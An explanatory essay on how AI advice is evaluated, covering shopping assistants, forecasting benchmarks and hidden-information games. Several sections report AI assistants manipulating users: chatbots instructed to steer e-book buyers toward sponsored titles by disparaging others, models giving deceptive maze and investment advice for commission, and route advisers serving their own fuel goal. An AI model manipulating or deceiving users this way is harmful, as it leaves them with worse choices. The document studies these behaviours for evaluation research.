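An assistant that knows exactly what a buyer wants can still prompt a worse choice by what it displays. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows this in a theoretical model where buyers comparing two products give too much weight to price or quality, whichever differs more proportionally, and too little to the other.

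Suppose a shop sells a top laptop for $44 and a basic one for $12. One buyer values the top laptop at $100 and the basic one at $40. The price difference stands out, so she counts only 60% of each laptop's value when she chooses. The top laptop then seems to be worth $60 − $44 = $16 more than its price, and the basic one $24 − $12 = $12 more. She buys the top laptop and gains $100 − $44 = $56.

Then the shop adds an AI assistant, which also has access to a middle laptop from another seller. With more competition, the top laptop's price drops to $42. The assistant correctly ranks the top laptop first and the middle one second, and shows her both.

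| Laptop | Price | Real worth | Real gain | Apparent worth (60%) | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | $42 | $100 | $58 | $60 | $18 |
| Middle | $28 | $80 | $52 | $48 | $20 |

Price still stands out, because the two laptops differ proportionally more in price than in quality. She buys the middle laptop and gains $52, which is $4 less than she gained without the assistant, even though her old choice was cheaper and at the top of the list.

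In the model, the assistant can benefit buyers as a group even though some of them lose in this way. An AI agent that chose for the buyer would avoid the misleading comparison, but sellers might respond by raising their prices. No experiment in the paper tests how often real shoppers make this mistake. But the model shows why an evaluator should score the purchase as well as the ranking, and why a test would not reveal the problem if its simulated buyer always calculated her gains correctly.

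### What real buyers choose to keep

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States shopped according to their own tastes. Each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. The average price was $7.40. One in five of the books they saw, chosen at random, was sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

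Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to an assistant that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the assistant only displayed sponsored books first. The other three had instructions to persuade people to choose them. Of these, one had no further conditions, one used a "Sponsored" label and a warning, and one had to hide its intent.

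| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Change in keeping the book after learning of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Assistant, sponsored books first | 26.8% | −3.2 points |
| Assistant, persuading | 61.2% | about −5 points |
| Assistant, persuading with label and warning | 55.5% | −5.0 points |
| Assistant, persuading covertly | 40.7% | about −5 points |

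Random choice would have produced 20%. The rate with the persuading assistant was nearly three times the rate with search, and the label and warning made no significant difference. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuading assistant reported noticing any bias.

The assistants rarely made outright false claims. They praised the sponsored books and related them to the reader's tastes, while giving the others short, flat descriptions or adding reservations about them. Disparaging the other books predicted a sponsored choice better than praising the sponsored ones did. However, Salvi and colleagues did not vary these tactics at random, so they can't be sure the tactics caused the choices.

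These results show that the assistant changed what people chose, but not whether it left them worse off. To measure how much participants valued their choice, Salvi and colleagues offered each of them $1 in place of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the version, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They conclude that the assistant had created genuine conviction, since people it had tried to persuade were as likely to keep their book as anyone else.

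That doesn't prove the buyers were unharmed. The offer shows only whether a book is worth more than $1 to its reader. A reader steered from a book she values at $6 to one she values at $3 would keep either one, and a reader steered from a book she values at 80 cents to one she values at 20 cents would take the cash both times. The keep rate would not reflect the loss in either case.

Testing a choice at several prices reveals more than testing it at one. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) tested language models as shoppers by adding sales messages such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of two otherwise equivalent products. At equal prices, six kinds of message each won at least 95% of the choices, so they looked equally powerful. The researchers then raised the price of the product with the message until the model chose it only half the time. The extra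 price ranged from 1.6% for the weakest of the six to 21.4% for the strongest. These percentages don't measure what a person would pay, but an experiment with people could offer different participants different amounts of cash for the same reason.

The e-book experiments were also too small to rule out a moderate loss. With about 400 people in each group and a keep rate near 35%, the standard formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about nine percentage points, so the experiments could easily have missed a drop of four or five points.

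Another problem is that participants decided whether to keep the book minutes after the assistant had praised it and before they had read any of it, so the keep rate has the same weakness as an early satisfaction rating. In the survey, people who had used an assistant were more satisfied with the experience than people who had used search, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to read it.

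After learning which books were sponsored, participants could reconsider their choice between the book and the $1. In the persuasion groups, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Some may have realised that they didn't want the book, while others may have resented the manipulation, which is how Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop. Having participants read the books might have shown which explanation was right, but logistical problems prevented the researchers from delivering them. They paid participants the price of the book instead, and neither the researchers nor the participants knew about this change until the choices were over.

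The loss may also have been small because the alternatives were good. Each of the assistant's searches returned the five books closest to the reader's request, one of them sponsored. A reader steered to the sponsored book still got something close to what she had asked for, and for free. Somebody steered to the wrong laptop or loan could lose far more.

### What an assigned preference leaves out

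Critics often call laboratory experiments unrealistic. Smith suggests asking whether what an experiment leaves out is part of the theory being tested. In tests of shopping assistants it often is, because part of an assistant's job is to help people work out what they want.

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and to state their preferences on ten features. They could answer directly or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People can usually say how much they want to spend, but they may have to see several necklines before they know which they like, and few have an opinion on viscose and lyocell until somebody explains the difference. Participants could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

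The team then built simulated buyers who start with only a few preferences and form others when the assistant shows or explains something relevant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when it was given a buyer's full preferences at the start. With the new buyers, only 27.6% of conversations ended with the buyer choosing the right product. A test that starts with a complete list of preferences can therefore make an assistant look much more useful than it would be to a beginner. The new buyers are still simpler than people, because each has one correct product from the start and never gives up a preference.

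*AcCoRD* (2026) tests assistants with simulated shoppers and travellers whose preferences can change. One shopper wants strawberry protein powder but will accept vanilla if strawberry is unavailable. Others form a new preference when the assistant mentions a feature they hadn't thought of. The best of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time.

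These changes follow a script, so the evaluator always knows which purchase is right. A real shopper may change her mind because the assistant taught her something useful or because it talked her into something. If the evaluator scores her purchase by her original preference, the assistant gets no credit for teaching her. If the evaluator uses her new preference, the assistant can raise its score by persuading her to want whatever it recommends.

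Tests with assigned preferences also can't measure regret in the everyday sense, because nobody uses the product. A student who asks for the lightest laptop may get it and find after a week that she hates the keyboard. In a simulated purchase, the recommendation would still get full marks if her assigned preference didn't cover keyboards.

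## What can forecasting questions show about advice?

Unlike a purchase, a forecast can be scored exactly without an assigned preference. If a user asks whether the central bank will cut interest rates next month, the assistant can't have memorised the answer because nobody knows it yet. A month later, anyone can look it up. ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, uses only questions whose answers aren't yet known, and the research group Epoch AI says this is why training data can't contaminate it.

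Researchers can measure the effect of advice by asking a user for a probability before and after she talks to the assistant, then scoring both forecasts against what happened. They still need a comparison group, because people may improve a forecast just by thinking about it twice.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

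If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the average score is:

Expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot control the last term, q(1 − q). The term before it is zero only when p equals q, so she gets the best expected score by reporting the chance she believes in. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not a proper scoring rule, because it can reward exaggeration. If she believes the chance is 70%, her expected distance is 0.42 when she reports 70% and 0.30 when she reports 100%. The same exaggeration would worsen her expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30.

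Now suppose the true chance is 70% and the assistant persuades a user to raise her forecast from 60% to 80%.

| Outcome | Score at 60% | Score at 80% | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70% chance) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 better |
| Event doesn't happen (30% chance) | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.28 worse |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.22 | None |

The advice is worthless on average because both forecasts are ten points from the true probability. But it looks good whenever the event happens, which is seven times out of ten.

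An evaluator can just as easily miss a real gain. Advice that moves the user from 60% to the correct 70% improves her expected score by only 0.01, while her score on a single question gets either 0.07 better or 0.13 worse. The evaluator would need about 660 independent questions of this kind for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, also warn that telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes many questions. Recruiting more people doesn't solve this, because a thousand people who answer the same six questions still face only six outcomes.

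### Two experiments with advised forecasters

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions in November 2023. Each answer was a number, such as the closing value of the Dow Jones Transportation Average on December 29 or the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December.

One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. A second group used the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had a much weaker chatbot instructed not to make forecasts.

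The answers were numbers, so Schoenegger and colleagues scored the distance from the true value instead of using the Brier score, and rescaled it so that they could combine the questions. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the deliberately poor one (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants was not significant. But when the researchers asked the assistants for forecasts directly, the good one was closer to the truth on all six questions.

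One question had a large effect on this result. It asked for bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, and some participants may have confused the hash rate with bitcoin's price. The median answer in the poor assistant's group was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data, so they treat this analysis as exploratory.

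The Dow Jones question, like the bitcoin one, gave a strange result. The good assistant's own forecast was off by 6% and the poor one's by 13%, yet people who used the poor one made smaller errors. With only six questions, we can't tell whether that was chance. The experiment also has no unaided baseline, since everybody had some kind of chatbot. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that people without a chatbot might have done better, though they think it unlikely.

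Ming (2026) did include people without AI in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. Her pilot used 30 live questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet real money on events. It put 78 people into teams of three, with 12 teams working without AI and 14 using one of four language models. Each team worked on ten questions together, but every member entered their own forecast. Ming multiplied the Brier scores by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25. She excluded one participant for an impossible score.

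| Forecaster | People | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Teams without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| "Automators", who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| "Validators", who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| "Cyborgs", who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The Validators would have done better by answering 50% to every question. The Cyborgs beat all four models but did slightly worse than the market on average, although the paper describes them as matching or exceeding it.

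Ming sorted people into these styles afterwards, based on how they had worked, so the table doesn't show that a Validator could have scored 3.8 by working differently. The Cyborgs also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and perspective-taking. In the teams without AI, people with more of these traits also forecast better, so the Cyborgs may simply have been good forecasters.

It is fairer to compare everybody who had an AI with everybody who didn't. The average score across the three styles, weighted by how common each was, is about 13.6, against 14.7 without AI. Access to the AI improved scores by about one point, whereas copying its answers would have improved them by about nine. That one point could be luck, because teammates discussed the same questions and there were only 26 teams. Ming is preparing a larger replication.

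Another 30 people in Ming's study worked with a model that asked questions and withheld its answers. The nine Cyborgs among them still scored 4.2, but the people who would otherwise have copied the AI scored 14.9, no better than the teams without AI. Participants rated their satisfaction with this model 1 to 2 out of 10.

### How good are the assistants' own forecasts?

Most of the models in these two experiments are well behind current ones, and AI systems have since become much better forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute tracks this progress with ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions, half of them "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and half "dataset questions" that a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics.

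The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The gap between the superforecasters and the top system, from Cassi AI, was well within the margin of error (p = 0.41), as were the gaps for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The word "likely" in the title is appropriate, because a high p-value means only that the data show no clear difference.

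A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, published a rebuttal titled *Not So Fast*. The company objected that the human forecasts all dated from July 2024 and that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone, with little chance to revise. They normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate. According to an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the 2024 forecasters and the latest models had also answered different questions, so the ranking depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute warned in its July report that this comparison becomes less reliable with time. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December.

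Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has recent human forecasts because its tournaments pit a team of ten professional forecasters against AI systems on the same questions. The professionals won clearly in the second quarter of 2025, by 20 points per question. In spring 2026 they led by 1.25 points, and Metaculus's margin of error ranged from a 4.87-point lead to a 2.37-point deficit. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of only 0.26 points in the latest tournament (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

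Some forecasters have also changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to competing with the best human forecasters, a year after writing that they couldn't. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he too has an interest in this conclusion.

Good Judgment's other main objection was that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench includes each market question's recent price in the prompt, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated with those prices at 0.994. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries, including the superforecasters, with the price they had seen. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

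Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to beating the market price. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market price on the day forecasts were due (lower is better). Cassi's system had a slightly larger margin over the market, but on different questions. Dominus argues that these two should be tested separately, since both sides had already singled them out, and on that test both beat the market. Copying the price can't explain such a lead. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some of their written explanations mention them.

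Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months, although their forecasts hadn't changed. On the 0-to-100 scale, always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The institute recalculates scores as new questions resolve, and the later questions were harder, which lowered everybody's score. Scores from different dates therefore aren't comparable.

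An assistant's forecast helps a user who has already looked up the market price only if it adds something to that price. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. An assistant that repeats the price could still help a user who has never heard of prediction markets.

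Asking a second assistant may not add much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three older models from different companies answer 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and when one model was badly wrong, the others usually were too.

### Answers that leak into old questions

Open questions take weeks or months to resolve. A new system appears in ForecastBench's main ranking only after 50 days, and its developer may have replaced it by then. Many researchers use *backtests* instead, in which the AI forecasts events that have already happened, using only information from before a cutoff date. They usually enforce the cutoff with a search engine's date filter.

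*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on 393 old Metaculus questions. Google returned at least one page that gave away the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search found an article from 2016, but a list of related stories on the same page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

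The team then had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, forecast 93 questions for which Google had found such a page. Its Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 0.11 with pages that contained strong clues or the answer itself. All 93 questions had a leak, so the effect would be smaller in a full backtest, which would include questions without one.

Saved copies of old web pages would prevent most of these leaks, but the model may also have learned the answer in training. Developers publish a date at which a model's knowledge ends, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that this date doesn't guarantee the model knows nothing later. Telling the model to ignore events after a cutoff date also fails, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably judge which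 of their knowledge dates from before the cutoff.

The choice of questions in a backtest can sometimes reveal the answers. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who gets this question in a 2025 backtest can rule out "yes", because the researchers already know the answer and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known backtest had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting.

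Backtests are even less suitable for studies with real users, who remember the news themselves.

### Writing and resolving the questions

A large set of questions can still be a small test if many of them depend on the same event. If 100 questions about government policy all depend on an election with two equally likely winners, an honest forecaster answers 50% to each and scores 0.25. A gambler picks one candidate and answers every question as if that candidate were certain to win. She scores a perfect 0 half the time and the worst possible score of 1 otherwise. Her expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but she has an even chance of coming first. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers could top a leaderboard this way.

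Prizes for first place tempt people in the same way. Schoenegger and colleagues reduced this temptation by awarding their three $100 prizes to participants drawn at random from the top ten.

Researchers can get enough unrelated questions by having language models write them. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that develops AI forecasters, gave AI agents 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, from which the agents drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents rejected any that were vague, trivial or hard to check, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed. Several months later, three more agents looked up each answer, and a fourth, running on a different model, resolved any disagreements.

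An expert forecaster checked 100 of the questions by hand, which took 13 minutes each on average. Three of the 100 had no valid answer because the data didn't exist or weren't available. The automated system made four mistakes, giving two wrong answers and failing to cancel two of the three invalid questions. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of all the questions should be cancelled, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, and that the system resolves 4.9% incorrectly. With only 100 questions checked, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%.

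Even a few wrongly recorded outcomes can matter, because they hurt confident forecasters' scores the most. If a user gives a 90% chance to an event that happens, and the system records that it didn't, her score worsens from 0.01 to 0.81. The average scores of the best two models in this test, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, differed by only 0.015. The system had the most trouble with questions about obscure events that might not have made the news. Its agents tended to answer that an event hadn't happened if a quick search didn't find it.

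The questions also resolved "no" 71% of the time. Many asked whether a large institution would, within three months, do something it had announced, and the institutions almost never did. An assistant that made every user more sceptical would therefore improve scores on this set, even if it had no information about the individual events.

### From a better forecast to a better decision

A more accurate forecast only helps a user if it changes what she does. In the umbrella example, carrying the umbrella loses 1 point and getting wet loses 5, so she should carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. If an assistant moves her from 60% to the correct 70%, her expected Brier score improves by 0.01, but she carries the umbrella either way and her payoff stays the same. Moving her from 25% to the correct 15% also improves her score by 0.01, but now she leaves the umbrella at home, which saves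 her 0.25 points on average. To measure the benefit of advice, an evaluator therefore has to attach a decision with known stakes to each question.

The choice of topics also matters. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench includes questions such as whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, while Good Judgment's own clients ask about new risks for which there is little data.

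People who want advice also tend to ask what will happen *if* they do something. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts like these among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. Suppose a nurse asks whether she would earn more in two years if she moved to another hospital, and the assistant puts the chance at 80%. If she stays, the forecast can't be scored, because nobody will know what she would have earned at the other hospital.

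## How do games with hidden information test an assistant?

Researchers can work out where every move in a game would have led, including the moves nobody made, which they can't do for the nurse's choice of job. The rules are fixed and the designer can see all the cards, so a program can often calculate the best move and the regret of any other move.

A game also lets the designer choose whether the assistant's incentives match the user's. The designer can reward the assistant for helping the user do well in one version and for misleading her in another, then compare the advice. Outsiders rarely know what a real shop or bank gains from its assistant's recommendations.

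What a game tests depends on who holds the hidden information. If the assistant knows something that the user doesn't, the game tests how much the assistant tells her. If every player has private facts, the assistant has to help its user bargain without knowing what the others want. If an opponent holds hidden cards, the user and the assistant have to guess together. The adviser's goal can also be hidden, even in a game like chess, where a player can see the whole board but may not know whether her adviser wants her to win.

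### How much would a biased adviser reveal?

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard game of biased advice in 1982. Suppose an assistant knows what share of her savings a user should put into a fund. Call this share ω, and let it be anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The user hears a message from the assistant and then chooses a share, a. The company behind the assistant earns fees from the fund, so the assistant wants her to invest somewhat more than is good for her. The payoffs are:

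- User: −(a − ω)²
- Assistant: −(a − ω − b)²

Here b is the assistant's bias. If ω is 0.40 and b is 0.12, the user's payoff is highest when she invests 40%, but the assistant's is highest when she invests 52%. Both know the rules and b, but only the assistant knows ω. Economists call this *cheap talk*, because the assistant can send any message without penalty and the user can't check it.

She can't trust an exact figure in this game. If she believed every number, the assistant would say 0.52 when the truth was 0.40. Once she expected that, she would subtract 0.12, and the assistant would have a reason to say 0.64.

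She can trust a vaguer message. Crawford and Sobel looked for stable outcomes, in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. When the assistant is biased, the most it can reveal in such an outcome is which of several intervals contains ω. The largest possible number of intervals is:

N = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number

For a bias of 0.12, the formula gives 1.60, so there are two intervals. Each interval has to be 4b, or 0.48, longer than the one before it, so the first runs from 0 to 0.26 and the second from 0.26 to 1. The assistant says which interval contains ω, and the user invests that interval's midpoint, 0.13 or 0.63.

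At the boundary, where ω is 0.26, the assistant's payoff is highest if she invests 0.38. That is halfway between 0.13 and 0.63, so both messages give it the same payoff. When ω is 0.20, the best investment for the assistant is 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, and when ω is 0.30, it is 0.42, which is closer to 0.63. The assistant therefore cannot gain by lying on either side of the boundary.

A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals, 0.04 allows four and 0.08 allows three. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the advice contains no information.

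With a bias of 0.12, the average losses are as follows.

| What the assistant says | User's loss | Assistant's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |
| Which of the two intervals contains ω | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| ω + 0.12, and the user subtracts 0.12 | 0 | 0.0144 |
| ω + 0.12, and the user believes it | 0.0132 | 0.0006 |

The two-interval advice captures 58% of the attainable gain. Even a naive user who believes the exaggerated number loses less than one who gets truthful but vague advice.

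### Eight language models as biased advisers

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave the assistant's role to eight language models. They told each model the value of ω, the payoff rule and the bias, which they set at one of five levels from 0 to 0.12. Some prompts only asked for a message, while others stressed honesty or told the model to maximise its own payoff. The study collected 39,569 messages, including later additions.

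Without further hints, the models stated ω plus the bias instead of an interval, which reveals almost everything to a user who knows the bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the stated numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale from 0 (the messages reveal nothing) to 1 (they reveal everything), the models averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the two-interval advice. This average excludes Llama 3.3 70B, which often broke the required format. Stressing honesty or profit made almost no difference.

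It isn't clear that this counts as honesty. A model that is given 0.40 and outputs 0.52 has either misreported the facts or recommended an action, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

The models also had nothing to gain by hiding information. The "user" in this benchmark is a *decoder*, a statistical formula that the researchers fitted to each model's messages after collecting them. The models added the bias to their messages, and the fitted formula subtracted it. Against such a user, the assistant loses 0.0144 on average by disclosing everything and 0.0496 by using intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness would earn them a higher payoff.

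### How a faulty decoder reversed a result

In an extra round, the researchers told the models how many intervals the theory allows. Some models then answered with intervals, but not always in the same format. The original decoder took the first number in each message and put them all on one scale, so it read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51.

At the lowest bias, GPT-5.5 stated a correct interval in 80% of its messages. But the decoder made the model appear to distinguish only two intervals instead of seven, and scored its messages at 0.17 when the theoretical value was 0.53. The analysis gave no sign of an error, so the model seemed unable to play the strategy.

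The researchers then decoded each format separately, which raised GPT-5.5's score to 0.54. They also searched the raw messages for correct intervals, so that no fitted formula could distort the result. For the four models that reason before answering, 20% to 99% of messages contained a correct interval, depending on the model and the bias, while messages from the other four almost never did.

Even the successful models may have reproduced the answer from their training data, which probably includes the well-known formula. When the researchers asked for an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly gave the correct intervals instead, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

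Any test that passes advice through a program before scoring it can make a capable assistant look incapable if the program misreads the advice. Reading a sample of the raw messages is an easy way to check for this.

### A maze guide and an investment adviser

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) built two advice games in which the assistant profits from bad advice. In one, a guide sees a whole maze and the shortest way out, while an explorer sees only the squares nearby. The guide earns money for each instruction, so it benefits from detours. The explorer can follow an instruction or challenge it. If the challenge is correct, the explorer moves two steps along the best route. If it is mistaken, the explorer loses a turn.

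In the other game, an adviser recommends one investment each month. The options in one example included these two.

| Product | Expected monthly return | Volatility | Adviser's commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal bond | 0.35% | 0.90% | $120 |
| Structured note | 0.15% | 2.60% | $3,500 |

The investor sees only rough ratings of risk and liquidity. She can follow the recommendation or pay for an audit, which replaces it with a second opinion and cancels the adviser's commission. In this example, the chance of an audit is 40%, so recommending the note still earns the adviser 0.6 × $3,500 = $2,100 on average, compared with $72 for the bond.

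The rules determine which advice counts as deceptive, so no judge has to interpret the wording. An instruction in the maze is deceptive if it sends the explorer off the shortest path. An investment recommendation is deceptive if it is for the product with the highest commission, lowest return and highest volatility. However, these labels don't measure the user's payoff. The explorer and the investor are also language models.

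Merrill and Srivastava wanted to find when a model settles on deception. They stopped its reasoning after different sentences, let it continue many times from each point, and counted how often it ended up deceiving the user. Across these two games and three others, a single sentence raised that rate by more than 30 percentage points in 16% to 58% of deceptive responses, depending on the model.

They collected equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses for this purpose, so their data can't show how often models deceive. They write that they never prompted deception, but they instructed the guide to try to keep the explorer in the maze longer, which comes close to asking for bad directions.

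### Twenty-five days of route advice

People played games with biased computer advisers long before chatbots. In *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions* (Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2012), 375 people chose one of four imaginary routes to work, 25 times in a row. Travel times and fuel use changed each day, and only the navigation program advising them had this information in advance. Participants earned more for shorter journeys, while the program was designed to save fuel.

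The researchers compared several ways of choosing the recommended route.

| Recommended route | Average travel time | Average fuel use | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 minutes | 6.20 litres | – |
| Fastest | 56.6 minutes | 6.44 litres | 63.6% |
| Lowest fuel use | 64.3 minutes | 5.88 litres | 31.0% |
| Compromise, more weight on time | 56.6 minutes | 5.76 litres | 70.8% |
| Compromise, more weight on fuel | 64.8 minutes | 5.08 litres | 52.6% |

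Recommending the fastest route saved drivers 7.4 minutes a day, although they ignored the advice more than a third of the time. The compromise that gave more weight to time saved them just as much and used less fuel.

Drivers who got the compromise with more weight on fuel followed it more than half the time, but their journeys were no shorter than those of drivers with no advice. The program got all the benefit, an 18% cut in fuel use. It had chosen its weights using a model of how drivers respond to their recent journeys. It recommended an 18-minute route that used a lot of fuel one day and a 31-minute route that used very little the next, and the driver took both.

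In a companion study, *Giving Advice to People in Path Selection Problems* (2012), the same team asked 701 people to find the shortest path through a large maze. Participants could see the whole maze, but it was too complicated to solve in the time allowed. Their paths averaged 142.75 steps without advice and 130.85 when the advice was the shortest path.

The program had its own goal, which was to avoid colour changes along the path. When it gave the advice it predicted would best serve this goal, people's paths averaged 142.33 steps, about the same as with no advice. People still rated the advice's quality 3.29 out of 5. Some followed the suggested path even though they thought it was poor, some ignored it, and others took shortcuts from it.

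### Three bargainers with private values

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which every player has private information. Three people each hold coloured chips, and a chip's value depends on who owns it. Players know only their own values. On each of nine turns, the next player proposes a trade, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accept or decline. Players keep any gain over their chips' initial value.

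Suppose a green chip is worth 90 cents to Ann and 30 cents to Ben, while a red chip is worth 40 cents to Ann and 60 cents to Ben. If Ann gives Ben four red chips for three green ones, she gains 3 × $0.90 − 4 × $0.40 = $1.10, and Ben gains 4 × $0.60 − 3 × $0.30 = $1.50. Neither can see that the trade creates $2.60 in total.

A computer that knows everybody's values can use linear programming, a standard method for finding the best allocation under a set of constraints, to calculate the largest total gain the group could reach. The group's score is its actual gain divided by that maximum. Nobody in the game knows everybody's values, so a score of 1 is an unrealistic target. Groups of people without AI scored 0.537 in an earlier experiment, and simulated groups in which the AI played for everyone scored 0.595.

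In the new experiment, 243 people played three games each, with a different kind of help in each game. An *adviser* proposed a move the player could edit or reject. A *coach* commented on a move the player had already drafted. A *delegate* made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players decided on each turn whether to use the help.

| Help available | Players who preferred it | Change in group score compared with people without AI |
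|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 |

The remaining 21% preferred no AI. Players liked the adviser best, but only the delegate seemed to help their groups much. The evidence for that gain is weak. The p-value was 0.033, which rose to 0.10 after correcting for tests of three kinds of help. The players without AI also came from the earlier experiment, so the researchers had not assigned them at random.

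Zhu and colleagues think that players diluted the AI's good proposals. In the adviser games, players used the AI for only 55% of their offers. When they did, they sent 71% of its proposals unchanged, and their edits more often made a trade smaller than larger. Only 31% of players changed an offer after hearing from the coach. When responding to somebody else's offer, players kept their original decision 96% of the time, even if the coach disagreed. This probably cost them money, since accepted trades in the adviser games created an average joint gain of 3.20 when players had proposed them with the AI's help, compared with 2.68 when they had proposed them alone.

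Dilution explains only part of the delegate's advantage, though. Trades proposed with AI help had almost the same total value in both sets of games, with 158 accepted trades worth 3.20 each in the adviser games and 160 worth 3.29 each in the delegate games. Nearly nine-tenths of the delegate games' lead comes from trades that players proposed on their own, which were more numerous and more valuable than in the adviser games.

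Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's bolder offers improved the trading for everyone. They also recognise that good bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves when the only help available was a delegate they couldn't overrule. Time pressure may also have mattered, because the model took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn. This left users less time to read and edit its advice but didn't affect anyone who had delegated the move.

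### Guessing an opponent's cards

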